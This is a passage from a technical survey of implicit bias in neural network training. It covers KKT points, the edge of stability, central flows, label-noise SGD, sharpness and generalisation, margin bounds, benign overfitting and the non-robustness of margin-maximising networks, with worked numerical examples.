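Each layer can also be optimal given the other when the whole network is far from optimal. In the two-neuron ReLU example, neither layer's weights can shrink while the other layer's stay fixed, yet the sum of squared weights is more than twice the minimum.

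### Infinitely wide networks

Chizat and Bach (2020) proved a global result for nonlinear networks with an infinitely wide hidden layer. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, they describe such a network by the distribution of its neurons. They measure a function by its variation norm, the smallest total weight of neurons that can produce it. Finding the largest margin relative to this norm is a convex problem, and they show that the limit of gradient flow solves it.

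The starting distribution has to cover every direction, as in Chizat and Bach's convergence proof, and the two-neuron example shows why this matters for the margin. While both training examples have the same loss, a neuron pointing along (0, 1) grows at a rate proportional to 0.5, and a neuron pointing at either input grows at a rate proportional to 1.03. If neurons start in all directions, those pointing at the inputs outgrow the rest. If all the neurons start in the same place, they can never spread out, and Chizat and Bach note that the network's limit is then typically not a global optimum.

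They also assume that the normalised distribution of neurons converges, along with the relative influence of each training example. These conditions are harder to check, and they leave proving them as an open problem. The theorem requires smooth neurons, such as max(0, z)² with a fixed output sign. For ordinary ReLUs they have only a partial result, which replaces the finite training set with a continuous distribution of inputs and adds an assumption they call "arguably too strong". Like the earlier proof, this one doesn't give a convergence rate or show how wide a network is sufficient.

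They also trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, and the results were consistent with the theory. In one run with very large starting weights, the classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution of the kernel regime, and only later in training moved to the solution that the infinite-width theorem describes.

### Wider networks keep the old KKT points

Making a network wider does not remove its bad KKT points. In *Embedding principle of homogeneous neural network for classification problem*, Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025) proved that splitting a neuron turns every KKT point of the smaller network into a KKT point of the larger one. The split replaces a neuron with weights w and v by copies with weights c_i·w and c_i·v, where the c_i are non-negative and their squares add up to 1. Together, the copies give the same output as the original neuron and have the same sum of squared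 weights. The paper also extends the result to deep networks.

The two-neuron example is a case of this. With only one neuron available, w = (0, 2) and v = 2 is the global optimum, because that neuron has to serve both inputs. We can embed this solution in the two-neuron network in different ways:

| c1, c2 | Neuron 1 (w, v) | Neuron 2 (w, v) | Sum of squares | Status in the two-neuron network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
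| 1, 0 | (0, 2), 2 | (0, 0), 0 | 8 | KKT point, not a local optimum |
| 0.6, 0.8 | (0, 1.2), 1.2 | (0, 1.6), 1.6 | 8 | Local optimum, not global |

Both versions compute the same function. The version with two active neurons is a local optimum because no small change can make each neuron respond to only one input. Whether a solution is a local optimum can therefore depend on how the network stores the function, not just on the function itself.

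Zhang and colleagues also proved that if the larger network starts as a split copy of the smaller one, gradient flow keeps it a split copy, and its limiting directions are split versions of the smaller network's limiting directions. Suboptimal KKT points therefore persist at every width, but the result does not show that random starts lead to them, because random weights almost never form exact copies.

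### Do random starts avoid the bad points?

Gradient flow can avoid some bad KKT points. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (2022) considers examples with the same label that lie in two narrow cones. As in the two-neuron example, using a single direction for both cones gives a KKT point at every width, but using a separate neuron for each cone gives a larger margin. The paper proves lower bounds on the margin gradient flow reaches that are high enough to show it can escape some of the bad KKT points.

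In a very small classifier we can follow nearly every start. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, study the network

max(0, w·x + b) + max(0, −w·x + b) + g

on the inputs −1, 0 and 1, with labels +1, −1 and +1. If |w| is greater than |b| at the start and the steps are small enough, the weights converge to the direction with the largest margin, (2, 0, −1), apart from the sign of w. If b is at most −|w|, both hidden neurons are inactive on all three inputs, w and b never move, and the total loss stays above 1.9.

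If training starts with (w, b) pointing in a random direction, half of all starts satisfy the good condition and a quarter are stuck. Of the remaining quarter, some reach the good region later and others never do. Every run that brings the loss to zero reaches the largest margin, so the runs that fail here are the ones that don't fit the data. But the two hidden neurons share their weights, which makes the problem unusually simple. When Nguyen and colleagues let the two input weights vary separately, they could prove only that training stays near the best direction if it starts close enough to it.

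Much of the evidence about larger networks depends on whether training leaves neurons with zero weights. Vardi and colleagues argue that in practice it often does not, which would make their positive result for two-layer linear networks useful. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* gives a reason for caution. Kumar and Haupt (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons from small random weights, and most of the weights stayed close to zero while a few grew. This pattern persisted after the loss dropped sharply and levelled off again.

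Kumar and Haupt proved that, under certain conditions, the pattern persists in smooth networks up to this next plateau. Their theorem does not cover ReLU networks or training after that plateau, so the small weights may still grow later. But as the diagonal example showed, they may not become large enough to matter until the loss is far below any practical value.

The most direct test of random starts uses a weight penalty. In *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026) study ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single input number. In the margin problem for inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels, the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, is 6, but they found KKT points with values of 7 and 11.

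Adding a skip connection, here a term a·x + b whose two parameters carry no penalty, removes these points. Drabik and colleagues proved that every KKT point is then a global optimum, provided the labels change at least three times along the line and the outer groups of examples lie on opposite sides of zero. The best functions are the same with and without the skip connection. It helps because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, so a neuron can be reversed if a linear term makes up the difference. The skip connection supplies that term without adding to the penalty, which makes possible small improvements that were not available before.

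They then trained such networks with Adam from random starts, using 60 random seeds per setting and a small weight penalty. They could calculate the global optimum separately, so they knew how far each run fell short. Among runs that classified every example correctly, those with a skip connection reached or came close to the optimum. Without one, the best runs also reached it, but the average and the worst runs typically ended well above it. Random starts therefore do not reliably avoid suboptimal solutions in these networks, at least when training includes a penalty.

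A suboptimal KKT point can still limit how complex the classifier is. Drabik and colleagues cite a bound by Safran and colleagues for the version of the problem that counts the biases as part of the size of the weights. If the labels change r times along the line, the classifier at a KKT point has at most 32r + 67 straight pieces, however many neurons the network has, while the classifier at the global optimum has exactly r. With three label changes, that is at most 163 pieces, compared with 3.

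The experiments do not show what happens without a penalty, which is the case the convergence theorem covers. The theorem does not cover the version with the skip connection, because that version is not homogeneous. Drabik and colleagues propose comparing long runs of unpenalised training with the global optimum, which they can now calculate, but warn that the direction of the weights may converge too slowly for an easy comparison.

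## How step size and noise choose among solutions

Most of the theorems so far describe gradient flow, but practical training takes finite steps and usually computes each one from a random subset of the examples. Either difference can prevent training from reaching global optima that gradient flow would reach.

### Which optima a step size allows

Take a loss with one weight, ½ · a · (w − w*)², where a is the curvature and w* is the optimum. One step of gradient descent gives

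new w − w* = (1 − ηa) · (w − w*)

The distance to the optimum shrinks only if the curvature is below 2/η, where η is the step size. With a curvature of 20, a step size of 0.09 multiplies the distance by −0.8 at each step, so the weight jumps from one side of the optimum to the other but gets closer each time. A step size of 0.11 multiplies it by −1.2, and the jumps grow without limit.

In a network, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction in which the weights move, and the sharpness is the largest of these curvatures. A smooth loss is nearly quadratic close to an optimum, so at step size η, almost every run that comes near an optimum with sharpness above 2/η moves away from it. Momentum raises this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the limit for the most common form of momentum as (2 +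 2β)/η, which is 3.8/η at the usual setting of β = 0.9.

In the linear model, every solution of w1 + 2·w2 = 5 has sharpness 5. Any step size below 0.4 is therefore stable at all of them, so the rule does not favor one solution over another. In the two-layer diagonal network, where w_i = u_i² − v_i², the sharpness varies along the line of solutions. For given w1 and w2, its lowest possible value is 4·|w1| + 16·|w2|.

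| Weights (w1, w2) | Lowest sharpness | Largest stable step size | Output on the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2.5) | 40 | 0.050 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 36 | 0.056 | 1 |
| (3.4, 0.8) | 26.4 | 0.076 | 3.4 |
| (5, 0) | 20 | 0.100 | 5 |

Gradient flow from a very small start approaches (0, 2.5), the sharpest solution in the table. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.06 cannot settle there or at (1, 2). The rule excludes some solutions but does not determine which of the remaining ones a run will reach.

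### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the examples at every step, usually reaches this limit. Training tends to increase the sharpness until it reaches 2/η, and the sharpness then hovers at or just above that value. The training loss then goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

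They observed it in eleven small networks trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, in larger standard networks trained on the full dataset, and in a transformer trained on text. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps in one run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit.

Step size can greatly change the path that training takes. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained a VGG image network on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation of gradient flow, and its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. To follow that path, gradient descent would have needed a step size below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps. That step size limits sharpness to 12.5, so the faster run went through a very different part of weight space from the gradient flow run.

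This is a problem for the convergence proofs that require the loss to fall at every step, because their step sizes are far smaller than the ones people use. The proofs are still consistent with the experiments. In extremely wide networks in the kernel regime, the curvature hardly changes during training, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw less sharpening as their networks became wider.

### Why the oscillations do not blow up

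On a quadratic loss, a step size above the limit leads to divergence. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why this does not happen in networks. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from the bottom of a valley in the loss, along the sharpest direction u. Let S be the sharpness at the bottom. The gradient is then approximately

∇L + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S

with L and S evaluated at the bottom of the valley. The middle term makes the weights jump from one side to the other, and its sign changes with x. The last term has the same sign on both sides, so every step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. As the oscillations grow, this push grows with their square, until the sharpness drops below 2/η and the oscillations shrink.

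Min and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with the loss exp(−θ1)·θ2². Every point with θ2 = 0 is a global optimum, and the curvature across the valley there is 2·exp(−θ1). With a step size of 1.1, the curvature limit is 1.82. Starting from θ1 = 0 and θ2 = 0.1, gradient descent behaves as follows.

| Step | θ2 | Curvature across the valley | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.00 | 0.010 |
| 3 | −0.161 | 1.91 | 0.025 |
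| 5 | −0.184 | 1.80 | 0.030 |
| 7 | −0.164 | 1.68 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 1.60 | 0.006 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.57 | 0 |

With large steps, the loss triples before it falls. Gradient flow from the same start goes almost straight to the bottom of the valley and ends at a curvature of 1.995. Both runs reach a global optimum, but the large steps lead to a flatter one.

Nothing in this example moves the weights back towards sharper regions, but in a network, lowering the loss usually raises the sharpness again, so the cycle repeats.

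### Central flows

The individual oscillations are often chaotic, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe the average path instead. Averaging the gradient over the oscillations removes the term in x and leaves the one in x². If σ² is the average of x², the path follows

dw/dt = −η · [∇L(w) + ½σ²·∇S(w)]

To find σ², they use the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. The pull of the loss towards higher sharpness has to cancel the push from the oscillations, which requires

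σ² = 2 · (∇S · (−∇L)) / ‖∇S‖²

If following the loss gradient alone would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the equation becomes ordinary gradient flow. When several directions reach the limit together, a matrix of oscillation sizes replaces σ².

Geometrically, central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. At the boundary, it drops the part of the gradient that points outside. The step size therefore sets both the speed of training and the boundary. Central flow doesn't minimize sharpness within the region, and a run that never reaches the boundary follows gradient flow throughout.

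Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the equations informally, but the equations predicted the weights, the average loss and the size of the oscillations in several kinds of network. The predictions were less accurate for very large step sizes. Higher-order effects and sudden spikes in the loss also caused errors, more often with cross-entropy (the logistic loss for many classes) than with squared error.

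*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extended central flow to momentum and Adam. It tested central flow on three networks with about 31,000 to 157,000 weights, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. For gradient descent, central flow stayed more than ten times closer to the average path than gradient flow. For Adam with its usual settings, it was roughly six to thirty times more accurate than the corresponding equation that omits oscillations. The error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the limit, and then doubled when a third did.

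The central flow equations now predict thousands of steps of small but real training runs. Nobody has proved that they stay close to the actual path, although *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) identifies a regime in which central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) observes that once several directions reach the sharpness limit of 2/η, the actual sharpness settles somewhat above it, which central flow does not allow. Central flow also takes more compute than the training it describes, so it helps explain which solution a run reaches but is not a faster way to find it.

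The larger gap is that both versions of the theory assume full-batch training. When each step uses a random subset of the data, the sharpness of the full loss does not settle at 2/η, though larger steps and smaller subsets both tend to lower it. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) reports that the curvature of each subset's loss along its own gradient, averaged over subsets, settles at 2/η instead. No equivalent of central flow exists yet for this case.

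### Large steps in linear networks

Linear networks allow more exact statements. Steps small enough to be stable can have a mild effect. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut found that in diagonal networks, such steps only shift the effective starting point. Larger steps can reverse the prediction of gradient flow.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, study networks with several parallel pathways whose outputs add up. Under gradient flow from small weights, the pathway with a slight head start grows fastest and ends up carrying the whole signal. Kim and Lee proved that this is a sharp solution. If pathway h contributes σ_h to one component of the target and every pathway has k layers, the sharpness from that component is

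k · Σ σ_h^(2 − 2/k)

With 20 layers, two pathways and a target of 1, the sharpness is 20 when one pathway carries the whole signal and 10.7 when they share it equally. Step sizes below 0.1 can therefore settle at the one-pathway solution, but larger ones cannot. In experiments, training with larger steps first concentrated the signal in one pathway, as gradient flow does. Oscillations then moved part of the signal to the other pathway until the sharpness fell to about 2/η, where η is the step size. An equal division requires a step size of about 0.187. With only two layers, the sharpness is the same for every division.

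Their theory assumes starting weights that line up with the target, but they saw the same change in a small nonlinear network. In the linear networks, though, every division of the signal gives the same output on every input, so the step size changes how the network stores the function but not what it predicts.

Kim and Lee's large-step runs stop at a partly balanced solution if the solution is flat enough. Other large-step runs continue to the flattest solution. Min and colleagues describe a proof by MacDonald and colleagues that, in certain least-squares problems, gradient descent converges either to the flattest global optimum or to a cycle around it, depending on the step size.

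### Noise in the labels

Once a network fits every example exactly, every random subset has a zero gradient, so the subsets stop producing noise and the weights stay where they are. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied what happens if we keep the noise going by adding a fresh random error, +σ or −σ, to each label at every step.

The weights then jitter around the zero-loss solution, in the directions that change the network's outputs. As in self-stabilisation, this movement produces an average push towards lower curvature. Nothing opposes the push along the set of zero-loss solutions, where the training loss is flat, so the weights slowly drift along it. Damian, Ma and Lee showed that on average training behaves like gradient descent on

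L(θ) + (ησ²/B) · R(θ), with R(θ) = −(1/2η) · Σ log(1 − ηh_i/2)

Here B is the number of examples per step and the h_i are the curvatures of the loss in its principal directions. For small steps, R is close to a quarter of the sum of the curvatures. Larger steps put more of the penalty on the sharpest directions. A curvature at 95% of the stability limit adds about three times as much to R as the small-step approximation gives, while one at 10% of the limit adds only 5% more than the approximation.

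In the diagonal network with the input (1, 2), the small-step penalty is |w1| + 4·|w2| when u and v are as small as possible, so label noise favours (5, 0). Gradient flow from a tiny start favours the opposite. If all the input numbers have the same typical size, the penalty is proportional to the sum of absolute values, and both methods favour sparse solutions.

The theorem requires that training start close to zero loss and that the step size be below the stability limit. It guarantees that training will at some time come close to a stationary point of the penalised loss, but that point may not be a local optimum. In the diagonal network, if u1 and v1 are exactly zero, label noise never moves them. Training then stays near (0, 2.5), although increasing u1 slightly would allow a lower penalty at the same training loss.

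Damian, Ma and Lee also tested whether label noise could move a network away from a global optimum that generalizes poorly. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation or weight decay, and flipped each label with probability 0.2. They started from two networks that both classified every training image correctly. One had been trained with full-batch gradient descent and had a test accuracy of 76%. The other had been trained on random labels first, following Liu and colleagues, and had a test accuracy of 48%.

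Training with label noise reached the accuracy of ordinary stochastic gradient descent from random weights when it began at the first starting point, and came within 1% of it when it began at the second. Test accuracy rose as the sum of the curvatures fell, and larger step sizes had a stronger effect. These results are medians of three runs.

The experiment shows that label noise can move a network from a bad solution to a good one without any new information about the images. It is weaker evidence that flatness was the reason, because flipping labels also changes the objective. In a two-class problem with the logistic loss and a flip probability of 0.2, the expected loss is lowest when the output is 1.39 in favor of the correct class, whereas with clean labels a larger output always lowers the loss. The noise therefore limits the network's confidence as well as the curvature, and the experiment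 does not separate the two effects.

The result also doesn't hold for ordinary training on random subsets of the data. Damian, Ma and Lee constructed an example in which the parameters circle forever under such training, so no fixed penalty can describe their path.

### Do flat solutions generalise better?

The case for flatness treats the loss on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. In a flat valley, a small shift changes the loss very little. Damian, Ma and Lee argue more specifically that, at a zero-loss solution, their penalty R limits how much the outputs change when the weights change, and this sensitivity appears in a known bound on the error on new data. Their version of the bound also depends on the size of the weights, and they call it informal because it leaves out higher-order terms.

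Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the best-known objection to using sharpness to explain generalisation. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant leaves every output unchanged but changes the sharpness. For the network v·max(0, u·x), trained on one example with input 1 and label 1, the sharpness at a zero-loss solution is u² + v². It is 2 at u = v = 1 and 100.01 at u = 10 and v = 0.1. Both settings give the same function, so they generalise equally well.

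A classifier's loss can also become flatter without its predictions improving. With the logistic loss and one example, the curvature with respect to the output is 0.105 when the output is 2 on the correct side, and 0.00005 when it is 10. Multiplying the output weights by five produces this change without altering any predicted class. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues saw sharpness fall for this reason at the end of training with cross-entropy. They used sharpness only to study stability, and did not claim that it is connected to generalisation.

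One reply is that training may never reach the rescaled networks. For example, gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 cannot settle at the solution with sharpness 100.01. Comparing networks that training does reach could still be informative. Another reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight. Kwon and colleagues proposed this measure in 2021 and called it adaptive sharpness. In the example, both versions of the network have an adaptive sharpness of 2.

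In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested these refined measures on image networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on larger pretrained models, including a language model, after further training on specific tasks. Even the adaptive forms of sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. Sharpness mostly tracked training settings such as the step size, and a larger step size improved generalisation in some cases and worsened it in others. In several comparisons, the sharper networks made fewer errors on data from a different source than the training data.

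Defenders of flatness can answer that correlations across networks with different settings are a poor test of cause and effect, and that deliberately lowering sharpness is a better one. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by training against the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights, and it often improves test accuracy. However, Wen, Ma and Li (2023) found two-layer ReLU networks in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, yet methods that minimise sharpness still reach solutions that generalise well, so flatness alone cannot explain their success. In other cases they proved that flatness implies good generalisation, and in others still, minimising sharpness led to solutions that generalised badly.

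Like a preference for small weights, a preference for flat solutions helps only if it suits the task. In the diagonal network, the flattest solution for the input (1, 2) with label 5 is (5, 0). If the labels come from the rule (0, 2.5), that solution returns 5 on the input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 0.

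## From the selected solution to accuracy on new data

Theorists have also tried to use a large margin to guarantee accuracy on new data. This works for linear classifiers because training approaches the largest margin. For deep networks, the convergence theorem shows only that training approaches a KKT point of the margin problem, which may not have the largest margin, so proving good generalisation requires a further assumption or a different argument.

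### What a margin bound needs

A margin bound limits a classifier's error rate on new data. For a linear classifier and inputs of length at most 1, it says that with high probability over the choice of training examples

error on new data ≤ (share of training examples with an output below γ on the correct side) + C · ‖w‖ / (γ · √N)

where γ is a threshold we can choose and C is a constant, apart from logarithms. If every training example has an output of at least γ on the correct side, the first term is zero. Leaving out C, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 examples then give a bound of 0.1. A margin of 0.01 gives a bound of 1, which every classifier satisfies.

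The bound works because small weights cannot fit arbitrary labels with a large margin. Suppose the N inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the labels are random. The smallest weight vector that gives every example an output of size 1 with the correct sign is Σ y_i·x_i, which has length √N. The margin is therefore 1/√N, and the second term equals C for any N. If the margin instead stays at 0.1 as N grows, the bound falls towards zero.

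The direction of the weights approaches the largest margin very slowly, but the bound does not require reaching it. Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that a linear classifier reaches a large enough margin on enough of the examples much earlier in training.

A similar bound holds for two-layer ReLU networks, with the sum of squared weights in place of ‖w‖. At a KKT point this sum can be much larger than necessary. In the earlier example with two neurons and inputs of height 0.01, training reached a sum of 200 when 4 was enough. This makes the bound 50 times weaker, so the same guarantee requires 2,500 times as many examples. In *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) give a similar example in which the input is a single number, and conclude that convergence to a KKT point does not justify using a margin bound.

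### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, calculated two published margin bounds for real networks. They trained five-layer networks on between 128 and 32,768 MNIST images, using one image per step. They stopped each run when the network scored the correct class at least 10 above every other class on 99% of the training images, so they could use the same margin γ throughout.

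As the training set size N grew, the test error fell roughly like N^(−0.43), while the bounds grew at least as fast as N^0.68. Over the whole range of training sets, the error fell by a factor of about 11 and the bounds rose by a factor of about 43. Both bounds divide by √N, but they also include the product of the layers' largest singular values, which alone grew in proportion to N. The bounds behaved better when each training step used more images.

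Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any better measure of the weights could solve the problem. These bounds rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and test error are close for every classifier in a set at once. A smaller set allows a tighter guarantee, and implicit-bias theory is a natural way to find a smaller set. Nagarajan and Kolter shrank the set as far as possible, to only the classifiers that gradient descent returns on typical training sets, and constructed a task where even this set gives a nearly useless bound.

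In their task, each input has a signal part, which points in opposite directions for the two labels, and D random noise values. One step of gradient descent from the origin adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signals reinforce each other, and each example's noise also remains in the sum. With their scaling and D = 1,000·N, the outputs for inputs with label +1 are roughly as follows, where ± gives the typical random variation.

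| Input | Output from the signal | Output from the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 |
| A new example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 |

The classifier is wrong on only about one new example in 25,000, but it is wrong on every training example whose noise we reverse.

Reversing the noise throughout a training set gives an equally likely training set, so a guarantee that holds for nearly all training sets must hold for both some training set and its reversed version. The classifier trained on the original has a test error near 0 but an error of 100% on the reversed version, so the guarantee's bound on the gap between the two errors must be nearly 1. A more precise account of implicit bias would not help, because the set of classifiers already contains only those that gradient descent returns.

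The same effect appeared in an experiment with a ReLU network of 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two classes that lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network's test error was low and fell as the training set grew. But moving every training point to the other sphere and switching its label gave a dataset as likely to be drawn as the original, and the network misclassified all of it.

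### Can uniform convergence still help?

In the construction, the classifier does worse on the reversed dataset than on new data. A useful guarantee only has to rule out the opposite gap, where the classifier does worse on new data than on the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem would not apply to such a one-sided guarantee, though they say existing techniques produce two-sided ones. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves that one-sided guarantees also fail in a similar setting, provided the same guarantee has to cover both a task and the version of it with the signal's sign flipped.

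Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a simpler substitute for the trained classifier. If h is the trained classifier and Q is the substitute, then

test error of h = (test error of h − test error of Q) + (test error of Q − training error of Q) + training error of Q

Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the middle term. In the signal-and-noise task, Q could be the trained classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This Q makes no mistakes, and restoring the noise weights changes the prediction on about one new example in 25,000. For linear regression with noisy labels, Negrea and colleagues choose Q to be the smallest weights that fit the labels with the noise removed.

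Nagarajan and Kolter considered the classifier without noise weights, but objected that a bound for that classifier would not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. The objection is weak in this example, where we can calculate the difference between the two classifiers directly. It matters more for deep networks, where Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that the trained weights split into a simple part that determines most predictions and a part that memorises noise.

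Glasgow and colleagues base their analysis on how close the margin is to the largest possible one, rather than on uniform convergence. Suppose a classifier with weights of length 1 reaches a margin of 1 if it uses only the signal and 2 if it uses only the training examples' noise. Suppose also that there are 1,000 noise directions per training example. Their formulas then give these approximate results.

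| Classifier | Margin | Share of the largest margin | Error on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Best mixture of signal and noise | 2.24 | 100% | Nearly 0% |
| Noise only | 2 | 89% | 50% |
| Same mixture with the signal reversed | 1.34 | 60% | Nearly 100% |

All four classifiers fit the training set. The best mixture consists mostly of memorised noise, but it contains enough signal to classify new inputs correctly, because the noise has little effect on them. Its margin is 2.24, while the classifier that performs at chance on new inputs has a margin of 2. A standard margin bound gives almost the same guarantee for both, so it does not distinguish between them.

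They proved that every classifier whose margin is close enough to the largest possible generalises in this setting when the noise is weak enough. They also proved a version of this result for two-layer networks whose activation function is between a ReLU and its square. For ordinary ReLUs, their analysis gives no range in which uniform convergence fails but a nearly largest margin is enough for generalisation. They leave open what happens when gradient descent ends far from the largest margin, as it can in the two-neuron example.

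### A proof for networks with one input number

Safran and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the KKT conditions. They study two-layer ReLU networks with a single input number, in which neuron j computes max(0, w_j·x + b_j) and has output weight v_j. At a KKT point,

w_j = v_j · Σ λ_i·y_i·x_i and b_j = v_j · Σ λ_i·y_i

where the sums run over the training examples on which the neuron is active. The neuron switches on or off at x = −b_j/w_j, and v_j cancels from this ratio. Neurons that are active on the same examples therefore switch at the same point, unless one of them switches exactly at a training example. Adding neurons does not necessarily add bends to the function. A more careful analysis shows that the number of bends between two label changes is at most a fixed constant, which leads to the earlier limit of 32r + 67 straight pieces for r label changes.

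A classifier with so few pieces cannot fit arbitrary labels on a large training set. Standard theory then gives an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

N ≥ C · (r·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

for some constant C. Doubling the number of examples therefore roughly halves the error bound, and the width of the network does not matter. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise and follow a rule that changes sign at most r times. It also describes the limit of unlimited training, after the training loss has fallen below the usual threshold.

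The proof that training gets below the threshold requires a wide network and an unusual initialization. For inputs between −1 and 1, three label changes and a shortest same-label interval of 0.1, the network needs about 490,000 neurons for a 95% chance of success. This width does not depend on N, but the initial hidden weights have to grow at least as fast as N². Some extra width is provably necessary. With fewer than about 1.3r neurons, training from such an initialization fails at least a quarter of the time on some tasks, however many examples it uses.

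### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, proved a result for many input numbers and noisy labels. They study two-layer leaky ReLU networks in which only the first layer changes during training. If the training inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, every KKT point has the same decision boundary as a linear classifier with weights

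z = Σ s_i·y_i·x_i

where the s_i are positive and of similar size. The network does not need the largest margin, because all its KKT points have this form. Gradient flow also approaches such a point from any start, whatever the width.

An example with two opposite clusters and every s_i set to 1 shows why this can generalise. Suppose there are 100 training examples, ten of which have the wrong label. Each input is a list of a million numbers, made up of a fixed signal of length 30, with the sign of the true label, plus noise of variance 1 in every number. The ten wrong labels cancel ten of the 90 correct ones, which leaves 80 copies of the signal in z. On a new input, the signal contributes 80·30² = 72,000 towards the true label, and the noise typically contributes about 10,000 in either direction. On a mislabelled training input, the signal contributes the same 72,000 towards the true label,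 but the input's own noise contributes about 1,000,000 towards the wrong one. The classifier therefore fits all ten wrong labels and almost always predicts the true label of a new input.

Frei and colleagues give error rates for two families of data. The labels in the new data also contain noise, so no classifier can have an error rate below η, the share of wrong labels.

| Data with d input numbers | Main conditions | Error rate above η |
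|---|---|---|
| The sign of the first number gives the true label; its variance is d^ρ and the others' is 1 | ρ between ½ and 1, d at least about N^(1/(1−ρ)) | About d^(½−ρ) |
| k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length at least M | d at least about N² and N times the largest squared centre length | At most exp(−N·M⁴/(C·k²·d)) |

For example, when N = 100 and ρ = ¾, the first row requires about 100 million input numbers and gives an error about 0.01 above η, ignoring constants and logarithms.

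The theorem holds when at most a fraction 0.49·a² of the labels are wrong, where a is the slope of the leaky ReLU below zero. This limit is 12% for a = 0.5 and 0.5% for a = 0.1. The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLUs, for which a = 0. The inputs must also be very close to perpendicular. For a = 0.5 and 100 inputs of equal length, the angle between any two inputs must be within about 0.024 degrees of a right angle. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so they cannot all be this close to perpendicular.

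### Selected solutions that small changes can fool

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that the bias towards KKT points can lead to networks that are easy to fool with such examples, even when more robust networks fit the same data.

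The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks and nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d. At every KKT point of the margin problem, subtracting a certain multiple of Σ y_i·x_i from any positive training example, or adding it to any negative one, changes the example's predicted class. This vector's length is at most a constant times √(d/N)/c, where c is the share of the smaller class. The vector depends only on the training set, so it changes these predictions for every network that gradient flow could approach, whatever the network's width or starting weights.

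A comparison of two networks shows why small weights lead to this weakness. Both fit 1,000 exactly perpendicular inputs of length 55, with 500 in each class and d = 3,072. The robust network of Vardi and colleagues uses a separate neuron for each example, with a bias that keeps the neuron off for all the others. The other network uses one neuron per class. Each neuron's incoming weight vector is a multiple of the sum of its class's inputs, scaled so that its length equals the magnitude of the neuron's output weight.

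| Network | Sum of squared weights | Change needed to alter a training example's class |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example | About 2,000 | More than 13.8 |
| One neuron per class | 1.6 | About 1.8 |

For a linear classifier, the largest margin also gives the greatest distance between the training examples and the decision boundary. In a nonlinear network, the margin problem limits the size of the weights, which can conflict with keeping the boundary far from the examples. For example, sharing a neuron among inputs of the same class keeps the weights small, but the neuron then responds slightly to each of those inputs, so a change that combines them all has a large effect.

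The sum Σ y_i·x_i also appears in the result on noisy labels, where it classifies typical new inputs correctly. A network can therefore have a low error rate on random new data and still be easy to fool.

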